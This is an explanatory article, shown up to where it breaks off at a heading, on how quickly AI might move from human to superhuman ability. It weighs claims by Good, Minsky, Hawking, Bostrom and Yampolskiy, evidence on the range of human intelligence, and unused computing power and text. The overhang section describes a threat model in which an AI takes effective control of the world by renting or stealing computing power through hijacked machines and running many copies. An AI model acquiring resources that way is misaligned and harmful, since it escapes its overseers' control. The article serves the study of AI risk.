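# Minsky, Hawking, Bostrom and Yampolskiy on a sudden jump to superhuman machine intelligence

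## What the four men claimed

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. People have disagreed since about 1960 over whether it would take days, years or centuries. Four people often cited as expecting a short takeoff are Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), who helped found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); the physicist Stephen Hawking (1942–2018); the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a widely read book on the subject while at Oxford; and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

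The case for a short takeoff draws on four ideas. The range of human intelligence may be narrow, so that a machine that matched a dull adult would soon surpass a brilliant one. A new AI may be able to use large existing stocks of computers and text immediately. A system might lack a single component and improve suddenly when someone adds it. And an AI that is good at AI research could improve its own design, which would make it better at finding the next improvement. This last process is called recursive self-improvement, and if its gains did not die out, the runaway growth that followed would be an intelligence explosion.

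All four men appealed to recursive self-improvement, but they otherwise made different claims with different degrees of confidence. Minsky denied making the most famous statement attributed to him.

### Good's argument

The usual starting point is a 1965 essay (dated 1966 in some bibliographies) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the central passage in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent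 anything else.

Most of the force of Good's argument comes from his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything must also beat everyone at designing machines. But the definition doesn't establish how large the next improvement will be. A designer more able than any human may still find each improvement harder than the one before, by more than its added skill makes up for. Good ignores this possibility when he writes "unquestionably". In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he named the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If the thesis holds, a first AI that can build a slightly better one leads, after some number of generations, to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Even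 then, the argument doesn't establish how long those generations would take.

Good had been working towards the essay for some years. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 report by Good. In it, Good imagined a $100 million machine that could be put to work designing a better one. By 1962 he had proposed that engineers first build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, something like a human baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

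Good also repeatedly predicted dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he wrote of 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed without such a machine. That record counts heavily against Good's sense of how hard the first machine would be to build. It has little bearing on his conditional claim about what happens after someone has built it, and the same distinction applies to Minsky.

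The mathematician John von Neumann also described something close to an intelligence explosion, in a book on self-reproducing automata published in 1966, after his death. He thought that below a critical level of complexity, machines that build machines would produce ever poorer ones, while above it each could produce others more complex and more capable than itself. Later writers may not all have taken the idea from Good, but they quote his version, and the phrase "intelligence explosion" is his.

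### Minsky in 1966 and in 1970

Minsky published his own version in "Artificial Intelligence", an article in the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*. The magazine republished part of it in 2016 as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a crude grasp of how it solves problems and a way to tell an improvement from a change for the worse. He saw no reason in principle why a machine should lack either. With a model of its own workings, a program could treat its own improvement as another problem to solve. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. But once programmers had written some that could really improve themselves, Minsky predicted, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

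Minsky thought it hard to say how near this threshold was, but wrote that "once it is crossed the world will not be the same", a line Yampolskiy quotes. He went on to write that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" on earth would utterly change human activities and aspirations.

Minsky's threshold is a machine's ability to improve programs as complex as itself. A machine might conceivably have this ability without human-level intelligence, and remain hopeless at most of what people do. Minsky didn't say when a machine would cross the threshold. He claimed only that what followed would be "rapid" if one did, and gave no figure for the speed.

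On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature by the reporter Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky predicted "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start educating itself at fantastic speed and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable".

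If Minsky said this, it is the most specific claim any of the four ever made. It has a start date, a duration and a mechanism, and the mechanism differs from that of 1966: the machine learns very fast, where the earlier article had it rewriting its own program. (Elsewhere in the feature Darrach credits the researchers at Project MAC, the MIT laboratory where Minsky worked, with the redesign version, in which each computer designs a more intelligent successor and so on indefinitely.)

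There are good reasons to doubt that Minsky said what Darrach quoted him as saying. Muehlhauser gathered them from three books. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI reports that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck's history mentions a long rebuttal. In an interview that David Stork published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped run the Shakey project and had spent a good deal of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He added that the team had been changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything, yet Darrach opens the article by describing himself hurrying down a corridor behind the moving robot.

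Darrach makes errors that anyone can check, which is a reason to doubt his reporting. He misspells the robot's name as "Shaky" throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He also writes that the robot, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, but by Crevier's account it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's denial is not conclusive, because the quotation embarrassed him and he was an optimist about machine intelligence. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Both forecasts look too hopeful now, but they run to decades, and a forecast of three to eight years would have been a sharp departure from them. In the 1997 interview Minsky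 recalled having shared the view of his fellow pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's endorsement of that view back only to 1981, so it does not settle what he thought in 1970. The rebuttal does not settle it either, since Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had kept a copy.

Darrach checked the forecast with other people in the field. He writes that all agreed the machine would come, but many thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark. This account also comes from Darrach, so the same doubts apply to it. In a 1972 survey, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers to show adult human intelligence. About 27% answered within twenty years, 32% between twenty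 and fifty years, and 42% more than fifty. The fifteen-year forecast that Darrach reported as common in 1970 would fall within the most optimistic group, about a quarter of those surveyed.

The *Life* quotation is therefore weak evidence of how fast Minsky thought takeoff would be. His 1966 article is much better evidence, and in it he left the speed vague.

### Hawking's loop and his snails

In May 2014 Hawking published a short article in *The Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They repeated Good's point that superhuman machines could keep improving their own design. That December Hawking told the BBC that a full AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

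He was more precise in October 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the answers. One questioner doubted that a creature could ever become more intelligent than its creator, and asked where Hawking would draw the line. Hawking replied that it clearly could, since humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. He drew the line at the point where an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI, because it could then improve without human help. Past that point, he wrote, we "may face an intelligence explosion" that ultimately leads to machines whose intelligence "exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

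Hawking's comparison with snails describes how large the gap in intelligence could become, and it is probably why people remember the claim. It gives almost no information about timing, since "ultimately" could mean in a week or in a century. His remark to the BBC adds that the process would accelerate, but a process can accelerate for a very long time before it produces a large change. Hawking also used the word "may", so he did not claim that the intelligence explosion would happen.

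Hawking declined to guess when human-level AI would arrive. He told another questioner that there was no consensus among researchers, and that people should not trust anyone who claimed to know that it would, or would not, come in their lifetime. He also did not say that the jump to superhuman intelligence would happen overnight.

Hawking's threshold also differs from Minsky's. Minsky's program had to be good enough to improve something as complex as itself, which is an absolute standard. Hawking's AI has to be better than human designers, a relative standard that rises as their tools improve each year. An AI could meet Minsky's standard well before Hawking's, and in the meantime make useful contributions to its own improvement while still being less capable than human designers.

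### Bostrom's three durations

Of the four, only Bostrom treated the length of the takeoff as a separate question. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he said he did not know whether human-level machine intelligence would arrive within years, later in the century or in some later century. He then asked how long the step from human-level to superhuman intelligence would take, whenever it began, and sorted the possibilities into three classes.

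- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

These bands are rough. A takeoff of three weeks falls between fast and moderate, though it matters little which label it gets. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that a slow one could not be ruled out. He based this on a simple equation, in which the rate of improvement equals effort divided by difficulty, and on reasons to expect effort to rise steeply around the time AI reaches the human level.

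People often quote only the "fast" half of Bostrom's "fast or moderate" range. It runs from minutes to years, a factor of hundreds of thousands, so a five-year takeoff fits his claim as well as one that takes an afternoon. On the same scale, even the disputed forecast in *Life*, in which a machine reaches genius level in a few months and incalculable powers a few months later, is a moderate takeoff.

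According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Bostrom argues in the book that a machine with general intelligence might think up to a million times faster than a human, fast enough to do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. This is the machine's thinking speed once it exists, though it can be mistaken for the speed of the takeoff. The takeoff would also depend on how much thinking each improvement requires, and on anything that must happen at the ordinary pace of the physical world, such as making chips.

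Later writers have given "slow takeoff" another meaning, which confuses many readers. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling of output within four years before it first completes one within a single year. Both doublings would be extremely fast by historical standards. Christiano calls such a takeoff slow because AI that falls short of superintelligence has already transformed the economy before the most dramatic growth begins. The takeoff could still be over in a few years, which Bostrom would class as moderate. "Continuous takeoff" is a clearer name because it describes a takeoff in which each system is only modestly better than the one before, however quickly they follow each other.

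### Yampolskiy's two papers

Yampolskiy wrote most directly about whether the loop can work. In the 2015 paper he set a demanding standard for recursive self-improvement, requiring that a system get better at improving itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not, because the system would be no better at improving itself afterwards. He noted that no such working software existed and that "the mere possibility of recursively self-improving software remains unproven". The paper then lists many obstacles.

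Yampolskiy still took the idea seriously. He accepted that physics and mathematics set upper limits on any self-improving system, but thought today's machines were probably very far below them. He also thought a system could stop improving at some point and still look like a superintelligence to people today.

Yampolskiy left open how long the process would take, asking whether it would be "seconds, minutes, days, weeks, years or more". He observed that a human baby has suitable hardware from the start but needs decades of education to perform like an adult. He did not know whether an advanced system would improve faster because it was more capable, or a beginner would because it still had easy gains to make. The period he asked about also ends later than Bostrom's, when the system begins to hit the physical limits of computation. That might happen long after the system had surpassed every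 human, so the process could take a long time even if the takeoff were fast.

Yampolskiy's claim that an explosion is more likely than not comes from a second paper, a reply to the computer scientist Toby Walsh. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) had argued that machines might surpass people without runaway growth. Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh's objections one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near*, and noted that he had raised nearly all of them himself in 2015. He also summed up his earlier conclusion that the singularity, by which he means the explosion, "may not happen but leans more toward it happening".

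Yampolskiy put no probability on this, and the 2015 paper is more balanced than his summary of it. It closes with the prediction that the debate will go on until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or produces a working example. In the reply, Yampolskiy conceded that one of Walsh's objections is strong. Walsh had complained that believers confuse being good at a task with being good at improving one's ability to do it. Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything, including AI research, and so would improve intelligence if that is possible. He leaned toward thinking it is, but admitted that this remains speculation.

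### How far, how fast, and whether the trend breaks

Much of the disagreement about sudden jumps comes from treating three questions as one: how far above humans machines would end up, how long they would take to get there, and whether their rise would break with the earlier trend. Amnon Eden surveyed the debate for a group called the Sapience Project in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016). His first conclusion is that "Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence", though the three parts can occur separately.

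A discontinuity, for forecasting purposes, is a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted. A takeoff can be quick without one. Suppose that one could score general ability on a scale where a typical human is 1, and that the best AI is at 0.5. If its score doubled every four months, the AI would match a typical human after four months and reach 16 after 20 months. It would be a thousand times as able as a typical human after about 11 doublings, or 44 months.

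That is extremely quick by historical standards, since evolution took vastly longer to separate humans from other apes. Yet if AI had already been doubling every four months, the progress in those 44 months would not surprise anyone who had plotted the trend. If a new system came out every month, each would be about 19% better than the last. This takeoff is continuous, and it is moderate in Bostrom's classification because the roughly 40 months above the human level fall within "months or years". If the doubling time were one day, the takeoff would be fast, lasting about ten days, but the trend would still have no break.

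The reverse, a discontinuity followed by a slow takeoff, is just as possible. After years of much smaller steps, an AI could leap from 0.5 to 5 in one release and then take half a century to reach 1,000.

Progress can also speed up sharply without a jump, and this intermediate case matters for reading Minsky and Hawking. Suppose that AI's ability doubles every two years until it reaches the human level and every four months from then on. Forty months later, AI would have about 1,000 times human ability, compared with about 3 times on the old trend, though no single system would be a leap beyond its predecessor. Minsky and Hawking described thresholds after which machines take over their own improvement. Thresholds of this kind imply at least a speedup, but a jump needs something more, such as a late component that makes everything else work at once.

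Walsh observes that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which is what a constant doubling time produces. By his own definition, the 44-month climb would count as a singularity even though it has no break in it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* summarizes him as also arguing that growth that looks explosive on one measure may look ordinary on another. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the 44-month climb is a straight line, though a sudden tenfold leap would still appear as a step. The deeper difficulty is that nobody has a way to measure "1,000 times human ability". Walsh supposes, for the sake of argument, that intelligence can be measured and compared.

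Sorted by question, the claims look like this.

| Who and when | How far? | How fast? | Break in trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1966 | "Intellectually superior beings" | "Rapid", with no duration | A threshold, and faster growth after it |
| Minsky, 1970 (a quotation he denied) | Genius, then "incalculable" powers | Months from average human to genius, and months more beyond it | Very fast self-education from the human level on |
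| Hawking, 2014–2015 | Further above us than we are above snails | Faster and faster, with no duration | A line where AI outdoes human AI designers; no explicit claim of a jump |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Far above humans in virtually all domains | Fast or moderate likely; slow not excluded | Possible, but his durations do not require one |
| Yampolskiy, 2015–2017 | Up to limits that are probably very distant | Open, from seconds to years or more | Open; he leans towards an explosion but calls the mechanism unproven |

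## Is the range of human intelligence narrow?

A machine's rise could look sudden even if the machine did not improve itself. If the least and most able people are close together on the scale of possible minds, a machine that improves at a steady rate will cross the human range quickly. People would watch it fail at almost everything for decades, briefly perform like a person, and then outdo everyone.

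How quickly a machine would pass through the human range of intelligence depends partly on how wide that range is. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers, uses an invented scale that puts rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the "village idiot" at 60, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. A machine that gained 10 points a year would take three years to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot, and fourteen more to reach Einstein. If human scores instead ran only from 60 to 62, the machine would go from village idiot to Einstein in about ten weeks at the same rate.

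Bostrom's chart in *Superintelligence*, which he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, resembles the squeezed scale. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* describes the chart as showing a minuscule gap between the village idiot and Einstein compared with the gap between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. The post disputes the chart, but explains that the spacing matters because it determines how much time people would have between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI able enough to threaten human survival.

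Even if the chart is right, it only supports fast progress up to Einstein's level. A short takeoff also requires progress to stay as fast above the human range.

### Good's baby Newton

Good made a similar claim in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in 1962, but about cost. In his sequence of lizard, baby and baby Newton, the last step added very little expense. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. If time is a rough guide to how hard the design was, the human part was at most 0.05% of the work. Good therefore suspected that the main problem was to build the lizard, whose chief handicap was a small brain.

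Good gave no separate evidence for the last and cheapest step, from baby to baby Newton. In an endnote he considered whether this step might be expensive because brains above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. That would explain why people are not more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and that a larger head would make people top-heavy. A machine would avoid the limit on head size and perhaps the one on neuron size.

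Good also acknowledged that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, leaving machines useful only for work that needs "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

Good was comparing babies, and he expected to educate his machine after building it, so his claim concerns the capacity to learn. A grown Newton and a grown farmhand also differ in decades of training, so the gap between them could be very wide even if Good were right about the cost.

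### Similar brains and unequal performance

People usually argue that the range is narrow because all human brains follow almost the same design. They infer that anyone who can build the dullest mind has nearly built the brightest. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that this doesn't follow. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Their owner is building another car, and hopes that once it can go two miles an hour it will soon be as fast as the others. But the slowest car in the yard may be slow because of a broken fuel tank, which an afternoon's work would fix. The home-made car lacks nearly all the design work that went into the broken one, and might need two more centuries of it.

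In the same way, a person may reason poorly because of a fault in a brain whose design could support much better reasoning. A machine that performs equally poorly may not have that unused potential. Grace adds the extreme case of a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. Machines outperformed dead people years ago, but they did not then quickly surpass living people.

She also explains why people would differ in ability no matter how hard intelligence was to improve. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people carry different loads of them. The resulting spread in ability reflects the balance between mutation and selection, so it gives little information about how much work an engineer would need to get from one end to the other.

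This objection removes the main reason to believe the range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. It is also weaker when machines resemble each other as people do. For example, two neural networks may have nearly the same design and differ mostly in size and training. The developer of the weaker one may then be close to building the stronger one.

Direct comparisons of human performance point to a wide range. AI Impacts, Grace's research group on the future of AI, collected several in *The range of human intelligence*. A 1957 study of scientific laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were already well above average, or they would not have been in the laboratory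 or the contest. According to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, the median practitioner of many cognitive tasks seems much closer to a complete beginner than to the best practitioner.

These figures measure output, though, and a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in output. For example, one mathematician may narrowly fail to solve every problem that another narrowly solves. AI Impacts also concedes that it is unclear how much of the variation comes from general ability and how much from learning or from skills that have little to do with thinking.

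### Chimpanzees, humans and culture

A different argument from evolution compares humans with chimpanzees. Their lines separated only a few million years ago, and human brains are three or four times larger but otherwise similar. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors, which are far beyond chimpanzees' abilities. A modest change in design apparently produced an enormous change in ability, so a modest change to an AI might do the same.

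The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution was not selecting for it. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on doing science or passing knowledge down the generations. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years, and when selection began to favour them, progress was abrupt. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should adopt such changes as they become available. The wiki article *Changing selection pressures argument* presents this reply as an argument for continuous takeoff.

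In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10% of their impact. He said that evolution had selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet they turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. Since natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, he argued, a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to open up many skills at once. He thought Christiano's reply explained why evolution found this addition late, but that the addition still exists and AI developers may find something like it too. He granted that people now train neural networks through vast numbers of small adjustments, which produces a shallower generality that could arrive more smoothly.

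Christiano's reply also assumes that developers won't overlook simple and powerful ideas for long. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questions this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He points out that the field dismissed neural networks after *Perceptrons*, a book by Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all such changes to AI. Christiano's argument depends on both being true. If they were independent, the chance of that would be about 15%. Ngo acknowledges that his numbers are rough, and he still considers the argument plausible.

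Other writers doubt that individual human brains account for the difference. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, argues that genes and culture have shaped each other for over a million years, leaving people dependent on knowledge that no individual could work out alone. An article about his work by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reports that chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers in tests of spatial reasoning, tool use, causality and quantity, and that humans' greatest advantage is in learning from others. It also cites Sir John Franklin, who died with 128 officers and crew when ice trapped them off King William Island in the Arctic. They had ordinary human brains but lacked the knowledge that had long let Inuit live there.

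If this is right, the chimpanzee case is poor evidence that a slightly better brain is vastly more capable. But culture can have a sharp threshold of its own. Ngo cites experiments suggesting that the usefulness of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of acquiring a skill correctly from the last, a chain of learners runs for about ten links on average before an error ends it. At 95% it runs for twenty, and at 99% for a hundred. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore have had large effects once copying was good.

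AI systems may have no equivalent threshold ahead of them. Language models learn from humanity's written record from the start of their training, so they don't have to wait for a culture to form before they can benefit from one. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, whose title refers to a sudden jump in capability, argues that human progress was bound to leap once people began to pass on most of what they had learned. Until then, each brain started from scratch and most of what it learned was lost at death, while evolution adjusted genes only once per generation. AI training doesn't discard learning in this way, so developers can't get the same sudden gain by fixing the problem.

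The chimpanzee case is good evidence that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in ability, but it doesn't show much about how likely such a change is in AI, because human evolution and AI development differ in what was selected and in who could learn from whom.

### How long machines took to cross the range

The time a machine spends inside the human range equals the width of the range divided by the rate at which the machine improves. AI Impacts estimated this time for several particular skills in 2020.

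Chess has the best record because players have numerical Elo ratings, based on their results against each other. Someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A beginner is around 800, and the highest human rating is 2882. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures the 49 years from 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. The span would be 40 years if it ended with the IBM machine's match victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish that the machine was the better player overall.

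Chess programs passed the best human player at close to their usual pace, though one might expect a sudden jump past that level if the human range were narrow. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006, then by about 47 a year up to July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. These averages are approximate, because the early ratings come from charts without clear sources, and computer and human ratings may not be strictly comparable.

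Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Even when programs take decades to cross the human range, the last part can be quick, and Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a system that broke the earlier trend despite containing little that was new.

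AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) covers the period from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw. AI Impacts warns that the data are somewhat unreliable. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) puts the time from beginner to high professional level at about twenty years.

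Image recognition went much faster. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a person or program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median of five people as the untrained human level, which is an error rate of 19%. A neural network beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The trained human level is 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two people who had practised the categories, and a network reached about 4.5% in 2015.

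| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| StarCraft | | High professional only | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The three-year crossing may owe a lot to the choice of baseline. Hardly anybody practises ImageNet, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after ten years of it. Chess, by contrast, has had centuries of competition to find its best players. But the difference could also be real, since every healthy brain is good at seeing but not every one is good at chess. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considers whether people vary most at tasks that human brains didn't evolve to do. It then raises driving as an awkward case. Driving relies on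 recognising objects and coordinating movement, which brains are well suited to, yet according to the essay, self-driving cars seemed at the time to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

The board games are evidence against the claim that machines always cross the human range very quickly. They are weaker evidence against Good, because a beginner and a champion differ in training as well as in the capacity to learn. People also made all the improvements to the machines during the decades these games cover. AI Impacts notes that the crossing times would be a poor guide if machines began to improve in a different way, for example by redesigning themselves.

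### Faster crossings in 2025 and 2026

Scores on recent tests have risen much faster than chess ratings did. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts the player in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. At release, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). The foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16% on 24 July. It reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

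Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, also rose sharply in fourteen months. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first used the original 50 problems and the second used a corrected set of 43, which Epoch had issued in June after finding many errors across FrontierMath.

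These gains are remarkable, but they don't show machines crossing the human range as the chess figures do. A Tier 4 score is the share of problems solved, and it doesn't establish how an average mathematician or the best one would score. Humans can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, but that doesn't establish what any one person would score. Test designers also choose problems that current machines fail, so starting scores are low by design. A model's score may stay near zero for years while the model improves, then climb quickly once it becomes good enough to solve most of the problems at about the same time.

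A short crossing of the human range would not prove that the range is narrow either, since a machine that improves quickly would also cross a wide range in a short time. The distinction may not matter much to anyone worried about having too little warning, because several months is a short time in both cases.

### Why "human level" is a wide band

All of this treats ability as a single line. People's abilities are correlated enough that it is often useful to place them roughly on a line, but machines have much more uneven profiles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the ARC Prize Foundation's first set of puzzles, while its preview version scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored barely higher on ARC-AGI-3, although the evaluation group METR estimated that it could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. No person has a profile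 like that. Scores also depend on the surrounding software. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on one with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that if minds can't be ordered from less to more intelligent, a graph of exponential growth has nothing to plot on its vertical axis, and whatever is growing exponentially can't be intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly argues that Bostrom sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do most of what people can do, which covers many separate skills, and sometimes to mean a single quantity that can grow at a rate proportional to itself. A reader's comment below the essay offers a reasonable defence: an AI could improve at several skills at once, becoming more capable in every respect without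 anyone needing a single number for its intelligence.

Even the range of human performance is hard to measure. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to find how long machines took to get from the worst human performance to the average, and from there to the best. It mostly dropped the timing and covered the machines' strengths and errors instead, partly because developers often test programs only against experts.

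Machines reach human level at different times in different skills, so the transition is spread over a period. They passed the best draughts player around 1994 and the best chess player in 2006, but in 2026 they were still worse than people at other things. Depending on which skills count, this period has already lasted more than thirty years or has not yet begun.

The length of a takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, depends on the chosen starting point. If the takeoff starts when an AI first matches people at everything, the AI would probably already be far better than them at most things, since its weakest skill would be the last to catch up. The remaining distance to superintelligence could then be small, and the takeoff would look short partly because it was measured from such a late point. If it starts when AI matches people at half of their skills, the same history yields a longer takeoff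 and more warning.

This is less of a problem for Minsky's and Hawking's thresholds because they concern only the ability to improve programs or design AI. But designing AI also requires several skills, including writing code, choosing experiments and judging their results, and machines may overtake people at these in different years.

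## Unused computers, text and copies

A machine that reasoned no better than an ordinary adult could still do far more work than any person if it ran a thousand times as fast, had read a national library and existed in a million copies. Bostrom argues that an AI might gain such advantages soon after it reached human-level reasoning, because the computers and the books would already exist. A stock of existing resources that a new AI could use at once is called an overhang.

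### Computers

A hardware overhang builds up when hardware improves faster than software. Suppose programmers take decades to work out how to make a program reason like a person, while computers get cheaper every year. By the time they succeed, the program may need only a tiny share of the computing power on sale, and its owners can buy more. In his 2014 book, Bostrom estimated that a million dollars would scale up a program that ran on one personal computer by a factor of thousands. Chips designed specially for the program might multiply that by ten or more.

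Bostrom's earlier version of the argument, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), relied on processors getting faster. If their speed doubled in 18 months, he reasoned, a human-level AI would then think twice as fast even with unchanged software. At that rate a thousandfold speedup would take about fifteen years, whereas with an overhang the AI's owners wouldn't have to wait.

Yampolskiy made a similar case in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They define a "hard takeoff" as one in which an AI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, which covers much of what Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff. They describe three ways it could happen. AIs might design ever faster hardware, or ever better software, or people might have enough spare hardware when the software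 arrives to run thousands or millions of AIs. The third route requires no further invention, only installing the program on more machines.

Their evidence was that supercomputers had already reached some estimates of the brain's processing speed. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed about 10¹⁶ operations a second and the five-hundredth fastest about 10¹³, while estimates for the human brain ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. They warn that the two kinds of operation are not directly comparable. No program had the brain's general ability to learn, so the missing part seemed to be software.

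Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that an AI with some money could rent computers by the hour. The budget for renting 1,000 machines for a year would cover 365,000 machines for a day, if that many were available at the same price. An AI might also steal computing power. The survey cites networks of up to 350,000 hijacked computers, and a worm called Slammer that infected at least 75,000 machines in half an hour. But a program that needs a hall full of specialised chips would gain much less from hijacked home computers than one that runs on a laptop.

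### Text

Bostrom's content overhang is the stock of human writing. His example starts with TextRunner, a research program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages without really understanding them. He imagines a distant descendant that reads as fast as TextRunner but understands as much as a ten-year-old child. At first it knows little, but its speed and memory make up for its ignorance, so overall it is about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it has read the whole Library of Congress, and it knows more than any human and thinks much faster.

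Minsky's disputed 1970 quotation contains a similar idea, a machine that educates itself. In Bostrom's version, however, the gain is available only if the AI had no access to the text, or could not digest it, before reaching human level.

### Speed, copying and Yampolskiy's list

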